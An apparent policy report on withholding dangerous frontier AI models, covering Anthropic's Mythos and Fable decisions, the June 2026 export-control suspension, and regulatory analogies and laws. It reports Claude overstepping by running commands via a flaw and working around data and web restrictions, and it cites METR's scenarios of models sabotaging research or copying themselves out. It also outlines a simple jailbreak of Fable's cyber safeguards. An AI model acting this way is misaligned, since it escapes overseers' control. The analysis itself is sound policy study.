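Anthropic had much more specific evidence when it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. In its tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The partners that received access maintain important software, so they could use the model to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

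Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect on April 2, five days before the announcement, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. A footnote in the model's system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the model changed the analysis in its latest risk report, because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than the models in that report. The discussion concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It covered known weapons, new weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks, which were the main reason for withholding the model.

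The best-known decision to withhold a frontier model was therefore voluntary, even under the company's own policy. Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger its policy had missed. But different executives with the same evidence could have released the model without breaking the policy, so the case is weak evidence that safety frameworks restrain companies.

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power also influenced Anthropic's decision, since AI companies were rationing it and Anthropic's service had been unreliable. That is plausible, but a shortage would not explain why Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the more useful criticism that Anthropic reported no false-positive rate for its cyber benchmarks, so readers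 could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist.

Anthropic had also been using the model internally for six weeks by then. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before making an early version widely available to employees on February 24. It later found oversights in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It found them before the decision about outside users, but after it had given employees access. A one-day review is weak grounds for letting a model with these abilities work on a company's own systems.

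Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares, so it had a financial reason to want its best model on the market. It also had its new cyber classifiers by then, though a reported jailbreak soon led to Fable's suspension.

Software maintainers had about nine weeks between the April announcement and the public release. Nobody can count the attacks this delay prevented, but its effect on Anthropic is easier to estimate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

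### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, a decision about finished models. He also announced a separate delay in pretraining the company's next model, which it had put off by at least six weeks, until January.

The reasons also differed. The training delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The release pause followed a finding that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its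 monitoring, a firmer response than the one-day review of Mythos Preview.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with looser classifiers than its predecessor had. The two decisions are compatible, because a more capable model needs better classifiers. But a company could use the same reasoning to justify almost any combination of releases and pauses unless it says how good the classifiers have to be.

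The Tech Trenches article makes a similar complaint about the training delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to continue. The complaint applies equally to the release pause. Anthropic could answer it by publishing a condition for ending the pause, such as the number of hours that expert teams must attack the new classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, and by asking the METR staff already working inside the company to confirm the result.

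A published condition would still leave room for argument. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that disputed judgment calls about blocking models seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland was discussing government decisions, but companies have to rely on the same immature methods.

OpenAI had also delayed a model that autumn. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that it paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks and then released it to a limited group of users. OpenAI had rated this model Critical for cyberattacks, the level at which it had promised, in its 2025 framework, to halt further development. How long such a halt lasts depends on what the company has to show before it resumes.

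### Releases with testing unfinished or unreported

Developers also release models before outsiders can tell whether the testing was adequate. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 before Britain's AI Security Institute could properly check the fix for a jailbreak the institute had found.

The fix may well have worked. Changing safeguards after a failed test gives a developer reason to expect a better result, but the new safeguards haven't yet passed a test. The people who found the jailbreak are well placed to check them. The institute had needed only six hours to find the original flaw, so even a short delay would have given it time for a useful second attempt.

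Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025, calling it experimental, but did not publish a model card, its usual summary of test results, until April. The company said it had tested the model before release. If so, its decision may have been sound, but people who used the model in those first weeks had no results to check. Calling a model experimental does not reduce the harm it could cause when anyone can use it. A developer that needs more time to write up its results can give the model to a small group first.

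### When to decide again

A decision to release a model depends on what the developer knew at the time. The developer has reason to reconsider it when the product changes or when a much larger group of users gets access. Stelling and colleagues point out that the risk can grow even if the model stays the same, because outsiders build better software around it or find new ways to attack it. A developer that learns of a flaw in one of its tests should also revisit every release that depended on that test.

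Misbehaviour in real use is another reason to reconsider a release decision. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the incidents it had reported that summer. Even small incidents can show that a model does not behave as its developers expected from its tests.

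The worked example illustrates how much one incident should affect the decision to release. A model that passed the test had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Suppose it then does something that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The chance rises to about 10%, and withholding is now justified if the harm from releasing a dangerous model exceeds about 10 times the loss from withholding, down from 87 times.

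Developers can set some of these triggers in advance. If a company released an agent on the assumption that it would overstep in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, it should expect about 10 incidents in 100,000 tasks. If that assumption were correct, the chance of 20 or more incidents would be only about 0.3%. Before anyone has a reason to explain away a high count, the company could therefore commit to reopening the decision if incidents reach 20. More serious events, such as a break-in to another company's computers, should trigger a review the first time they happen.

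Regular reviews can catch slower changes. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover all its models, including ones released long before. But reviews at that pace are too slow for a new jailbreak, which can spread within hours. Staff on duty need the authority to suspend access immediately, and restoring access should require the same signatures as the original release.

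## The case for withholding a model that fails

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, its own policy did not require it to. Anyone who thinks developers in general should hold back a model that fails its tests needs an argument that would also apply to a less cautious company. The argument has five premises:

1. Releasing some models could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Tests give real information about which models these are.
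3. The developer would bear only part of the harm.
4. Withholding a model that fails costs less than the expected harm from releasing it.
5. A test with no consequence gives a developer little reason to pass it.

A model "fails" here if tests reveal a dangerous ability or tendency and the safeguards do not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the premises about harm, tests and cost are true of a model, its developer should withhold it. The premises about consequences and who bears the harm are reasons not to leave that decision to the developer.

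### Harm that nobody can undo

Sam Altman told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Societies already treat most new products this way. Banks can refund some victims of fraud, and a company can correct a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. If developers withheld every model that might do some harm, they would never release anything.

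Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has started a pandemic. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The damage from a cyberattack is only partly reversible, since a hospital can restore its records from backups but patients may die while its systems are down.

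In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an essay for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2026) objects that attackers already exploit insecure code and outdated equipment in critical systems without AI, so governments should fix those systems rather than suppress the models. Governments should fix them, but repairs take time, and attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out. Better software also would not stop a biological weapon.

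### Whether tests are good enough for a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether AI suits "approval regulation", in which a company has to test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way. Its reviewers mostly know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can often estimate how likely it is from data on many patients. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of how likely someone is to start a pandemic with an AI model's help.

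Testers also tend to look for disasters they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

This is a strong objection to treating a test result as a measurement of risk. But the argument for withholding requires only that dangerous models fail the test much more often than safe ones, and that the stakes are high enough to justify some false alarms. Some cyber tests now distinguish very clearly between models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models took over their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

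It is much less clear how dangerous the Astra models would be to a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network had no human defenders, that AISI had turned off some of the Windows protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

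Tests of safeguards are less open to this objection. When a red team gets a model to give detailed help with a weapon, the testers have seen the safeguards fail and don't have to infer it from a simulation. A veto is easiest to justify on this kind of evidence. If the evidence is only a forecast from a benchmark, the hold should be short, and the developer should be able to end it by passing a better test.

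Unreliable tests are not a general reason for release, either, because they also make a pass less reassuring.

### Who bears the harm

A developer has a lot to lose from a disaster. Anthropic's planned share offering would value it at nearly $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, and a catastrophe involving Claude could destroy much of that value. Fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation gives the company a reason to be careful, but it may not make the company careful enough.

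But shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, and the rest costs its owners nothing. A small developer has even less to lose. The Common Dreams essay adds that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that a company can pay for the harm afterward, but no payment can compensate people who have died.

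A delay, by contrast, starts costing the company money immediately. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and it can't cancel about 80% of that. The part it can't cancel averages roughly $41 billion a year, which it owes whether or not it has a new model to sell.

### If a rival releases the same ability anyway

On April 30, 2026, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview, the programmer Simon Willison noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to it at finding security flaws. GPT-5.5 was already generally available (Willison, 2026). If attackers can get the same help from another company, withholding a model seems to give up its benefits without preventing any harm.

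Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were probably less alike than they first appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that several benchmarks were too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the version Anthropic gave its partners was seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. The 90% confidence intervals overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5), so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

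Open-weight models make any lead temporary. In July, AISI found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly, but a developer that withholds a model should assume that this may delay access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

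If a model would do more harm than good while available, withholding it is worthwhile even if a rival will release an equally capable and equally dangerous one in six months. Withholding then prevents only six months of harm, but the public also loses only six months of benefits, because people can use the rival's model afterward. Competition mainly makes withholding worse for the developer, whose customers may leave and not come back.

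This reasoning fails if withholding would only postpone a single catastrophe until the rival's release. Withholding then helps only if people use the delay to prepare, as Anthropic's partners tried to do with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations recorded in their software was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

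The defenders found many more flaws, but the delay may not be the only reason. Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software.

A more basic problem with the argument from competitors is that every competitor can use it. If three companies each have a dangerous model, and each releases it because the other two will, the public faces all three models. The argument gives one company a good reason not to wait alone, but it is a much weaker objection to a rule that makes all three wait.

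Castro replies that an American rule would not bind foreign developers, and that anyone could still download their models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body whose rules would eventually cover every frontier model in the American market, whatever its origin. But TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that Hassabis does not explain how it would compel Chinese developers to take part. The United States could keep an unapproved Chinese model out of American products, but it could not stop an attacker from downloading the weights. Castro is right on this point, so a national rule can give defenders time but can't permanently keep an ability from attackers.

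### What slow approval costs: the case of medicines

Approving medicines too slowly can kill people. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked before they could sell it. The essay *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a 1973 analysis by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that the requirement greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. In 1974 Wardell described a "drug lag", meaning that American patients waited longer for new drugs than patients in other developed countries.

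Congress acted after the thalidomide disaster of 1961, which *Drug safety* calls a watershed. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety, and that delay clearly prevented harm.

Under a change in American law, drug companies began paying fees to the FDA in 1992, and the agency agreed to meet review deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) converted the economic gains from faster access into health gains and estimated that they were equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 life years. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

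That limit depends on how many injuries doctors and patients reported. One bad approval can cancel the benefits of many good ones. At 16 years of life lost per death, about 19,000 deaths would cancel even the largest estimate of the gain. Estimates of the deaths from one painkiller, Vioxx, are higher than that, though the FDA might have approved Vioxx under slower reviews too.

Regulators later withdraw few of the drugs they approve. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, less than 2% of the FDA's new drug approvals between 1950 and 2011 ended in withdrawal. The low figure could mean either that reviewers stop most harmful drugs or that they are so strict that they also stop many good ones.

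These findings apply only partly to AI. Frontier developers, like drug companies, know more about their products than customers do. They also make most of their money from new products, so they have reason to stay on good terms with a regulator whose approval they will need again. But much of the delay in medicine comes from proving that a drug works, and most proposals for vetting AI would not require a developer to prove that its model is useful. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a drug is a fixed molecule, whereas customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval.

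The people at risk also differ. A patient with a deadly disease, such as pancreatic cancer, may reasonably take a drug that probably won't work. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* reports that the usual standard for new drugs allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective one, but that weighing this harm against the harm of rejecting an effective drug would justify 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer. The same method would justify a stricter standard where a wrong approval could kill many people who never agreed to the risk.

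### Aircraft and nuclear plants

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse the release of an AI model. The FAA approves a design before airlines carry passengers in it, and can ground every aircraft of that design if a fault appears. It had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. The FAA let it fly again only after Boeing had made changes.

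A regulator could do the same with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not with one that people have downloaded. The FAA also understands well why metal cracks and engines fail, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable understanding of catastrophic risks.

Castro notes that FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Much of that time overlaps with the manufacturer's own design and testing, so not all of it is delay. But if a model stays at the frontier for six months, a five-year review would span ten generations of models. A 30-day review, the longest that Hassabis proposes, would take up about one of those six months. AI vetting could copy the FAA's powers, but it would have to work much faster.

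Nuclear power is the closest comparison for harm to bystanders. An accident can injure people who never used the plant's electricity, so American regulators license a plant before its owner starts building. Carpenter and Ezell note that it is also hard to build a reactor outside the regulated system. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are also hard to hide. The comparison no longer holds once the model is trained, because a thief can copy its weights.

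The effects of nuclear licensing delays are hard to separate from those of construction costs, borrowing costs and changing demand for electricity. But delays can lead to deaths if coal plants run longer in the meantime and pollute the air. As with medicines, waiting is not always the safer choice. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble weapons-usable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need stronger measures than the power to block a release.

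### Whether strict rules favour large firms

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", saying it used fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) quotes the accusation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance.

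Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the proposal is right, but the proposal could reduce competition. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may even work best in an industry with only a few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them all. Supporters of vetting should admit that market concentration would make their system easier to run.

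Most proposals address this by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act would impose the strictest duties on the largest companies, and King points out that the vast majority of AI companies would have no duties under it. But a blanket exemption would also cover small but dangerous models like the hypothetical Pipette. If the government paid to screen such models, a start-up would not have to pay for testing and would have to withhold its model only if it failed.

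### The danger that stays inside the company

Withholding a model keeps it from the public, but the model still exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, describes what can go wrong in the meantime:

- **Theft.** Spies or criminals could steal the weights and use the model without safeguards.
- **Internal misuse.** A few employees could use a very powerful model in secret for their own purposes.
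- **Misaligned behaviour.** The model could sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers, or manipulate people into helping it.

Crash-testing cars before sale works because the main danger begins when people drive them, but some of the danger from AI begins during training. METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end public access or internal use, but someone could still steal the weights.

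The breach of Hugging Face 18 months later supported METR's argument. It began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule against releasing dangerous models would not have prevented it.

METR calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure" but wants more effort on other measures as well. It says developers should forecast a model's abilities before training it and avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. They should test for dangerous abilities before employees use the model widely, protect the weights, and monitor internal use. METR also wants companies to publish how they make these decisions, and it wants stronger protection for whistleblowers.

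The objection is therefore a good reason to add rules for internal use, but not to release a model that has failed. Releasing it would leave the internal dangers in place and give far more people the chance to misuse it.

Withholding could still make those dangers worse. A company that can't sell its best model has more reason to use it for internal research. A rule that blocks release should therefore also limit internal use, at least when the model failed because of how it behaved.

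### A test without a consequence

A developer whose model fails a voluntary test can fix it or release it anyway. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review that might not have let the government block a model. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

Carpenter and Ezell explain why a regulator's veto changes how companies test. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would need to satisfy itself, so the company runs more tests and follows the required methods more closely. The regulator also checks the methods carefully because its decision depends on the results.

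Drug companies' behaviour after approval gives some evidence that the FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Companies promised the FDA 85 further studies of drugs it approved in 2008. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments, or 31%. Some of the other studies may have needed more than five years, so the figure probably exaggerates the neglect.

Publicity is also a consequence of failing a test, and for some faults it may be enough. If a system card reveals that an agent deletes customers' files, customers will avoid it. But few will leave because a model could help someone else make a pathogen.

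The best argument against letting a failed test block release is that it gives developers a reason not to find problems. If failing a test stops a launch, a company may choose easy tests or make little effort to draw out the model's full ability. The rule therefore works only if the developer does not control the tests and a missing or weak test counts against release just as a bad result does.

### Third Way's proposal and its critics

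In *Check Before Launch*, an August memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that American law require a review of every frontier model and forbid the release of any that fails. Sexton notes that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a weak example because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but the other two examples support the point.

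Sexton argues that the government can already stop a release but lacks a proper process for doing so. In June 2026 it used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak. The government had made no systematic finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models, and it left GPT-5.5 alone, though Sexton considers the two similarly capable. On this view, the government has a veto either way, and the choice is whether to make it predictable or leave it improvised.

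Under Sexton's plan, testing would continue throughout development and after release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, officials would explain their decisions as openly as possible, and any block would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could review models. CAISI would need at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current budget.

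The memo acknowledges weaknesses in both options. Government agencies can take years over decisions that AI developers need in weeks, and a president could use the power against a disfavoured company. Private verifiers might become rubber stamps for the developers that pay them.

Castro considers the political danger decisive. Once a company needs permission to release a product, technical decisions become political ones, and developers compete for officials' favour. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the government would have had much more leverage if it could have held up all the company's models. Castro also compares AI models to publishing, for which the United States has long rejected prior approval. Castro would rather expand CAISI's voluntary testing and develop safeguards for specific risks.

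The comparison with publishing is more apt for a model that writes essays than for an agent that breaks into computers. The warning about politics is much stronger, but Fable 5 was suspended without any licensing law, so declining to pass one does not keep politics out. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the current approach might be worse. A process set by Congress would at least provide public explanations of decisions, a chance to appeal and legal limits on what officials can do. Critics who fear political interference therefore have good reason to prefer a narrow law to the current approach.

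### Three conclusions that people run together

The developer should withhold the model if the harm would be severe, the test is informative, and the expected harm outweighs the downsides of waiting. Not every bad result justifies withholding, because some failures are minor and some safeguards are good enough. Someone can accept this conclusion and still agree with Castro that the law should not require government approval.

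A law requiring developers to withhold models that fail is justified only if developers would be likely to release dangerous models without it, and if enforcing it does no more damage than it prevents. The evidence on incentives supports the first condition, since a developer bears only part of the harm and competition pushes it to hurry. Whether the second condition holds depends on how narrow and fast the process is. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to consider approval regulation seriously, but sets out several steps they should pursue before applying it to frontier models.

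**An official should decide.** A law can forbid dangerous releases without letting an official decide which models to withhold. For example, it could ban releasing any model with a known jailbreak for weapons advice and leave enforcement to the courts. Supporters of regulation disagree about who should judge. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release. By October, Anthropic was proposing a bill under which only federal judges could halt a model, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Hassabis would have an industry-funded body test models under government oversight.

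An official can act quickly and use classified information, which matters most when a danger is imminent. A court is slower and knows less about AI, but a president can't easily pressure it. One reasonable compromise would let an official impose a hold of a few weeks that lapses unless a judge extends it.

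## Who can block a release, and under what limits

A short hold that lapses unless a judge extends it would need a new law in the United States. American officials can stretch older powers to cover AI, and in June 2026 they used one to take two models away from customers worldwide. The European Commission has a power written for the purpose, but it is mostly useful after a release. Chinese authorities can keep a chatbot from the public by declining to register it.

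### Europe can have a model withdrawn

A developer doesn't need the EU's permission to release a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents or test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger.

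The Commission can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The developer can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes any fine, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission would probably be too slow to respond to a jailbreak that spreads within hours, because it has to gather evidence and will usually talk to the developer first. The Act also sets no end date for a restriction, so the developer would have to persuade the Commission or a court to lift it.

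### California and New York can fine, but not stop

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and no state official can use it to stop a release. A large developer must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

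New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

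California can punish a developer that releases a model in violation of its own framework, but only if the developer promised in the framework to hold such a model back.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026). The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. If officials dislike what they find, or don't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

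Anthropic had already given officials early access to Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government was among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, the government told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

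### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico account, cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

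Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, publicly described the bypass, which was simple. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, in several manual steps. Moussouris concluded that this should never have led to export controls, according to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

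The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration started early that day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Officials also said they could not reach Dario Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first tried to reach Amodei around noon, and he joined the talks about 75 minutes later.

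Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities in general. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also said other available models could do the same things, but officials still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

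Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". About four hours passed between Amodei's joining the talks and the letter, enough time for both long appeals and the 90-minute ultimatum. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. That is an odd ground for an export control, since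 how a company responds to officials doesn't change what its model can do. The response would matter if it had led officials to conclude that Anthropic would not fix a serious fault.

Officials may also have had evidence they did not share. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that officials had never mentioned the suspicion in their conversations with the company, and that it blocks access from inside China.

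Over the next two weeks Anthropic's staff worked with officials and with Amazon on the report. On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos came back before Fable although it has fewer safeguards; its users were vetted organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The order of June 2 did not require approval for any model, but Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

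Anthropic sets out its technical case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave eight other models the task in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, accepting that it would also interrupt routine programming more often. The company says that testers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

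Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong incentive to play down the bypass. But Moussouris independently reached the same view, and the government has published no technical finding that contradicts it. On the public evidence, the safeguards failed to block something Anthropic wanted blocked, but attackers gained almost nothing new from the failure.

Officials could not be sure of this on the Friday, when they had only a credible company's report about a model that had been public for three days. A hold of a few days while CAISI repeated the test would have been easy to defend. Mowshowitz regards the jailbreak claim as baseless, but still thinks that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and that the White House needs the power to demand it. An 18-day suspension with no published condition for ending it is much harder to justify. In a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's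 office (2026), members of Congress were still asking the Commerce Department who would decide whether access could resume.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Such a letter takes effect at once. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the department had not consulted other agencies through the formal review it uses for licence applications, and did not have to. He also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

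The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 statute that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require licences where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives some factual basis for the second ground, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person in every country.

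Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the more basic question of whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights or the source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.

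The government's best reply is that access could transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. But export rules already deal with a similar case. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to make a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any such item.

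Anthropic obeyed the order and did not sue. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. A developer in Anthropic's position has little reason to spend months in court when negotiating could get its product back in weeks. The government can therefore keep a power with a doubtful legal basis, because no company with enough at stake waits for a ruling.

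The block also worked partly by accident. Its terms restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, it could have kept serving Americans, including criminals who could misuse the model as easily as foreign ones.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

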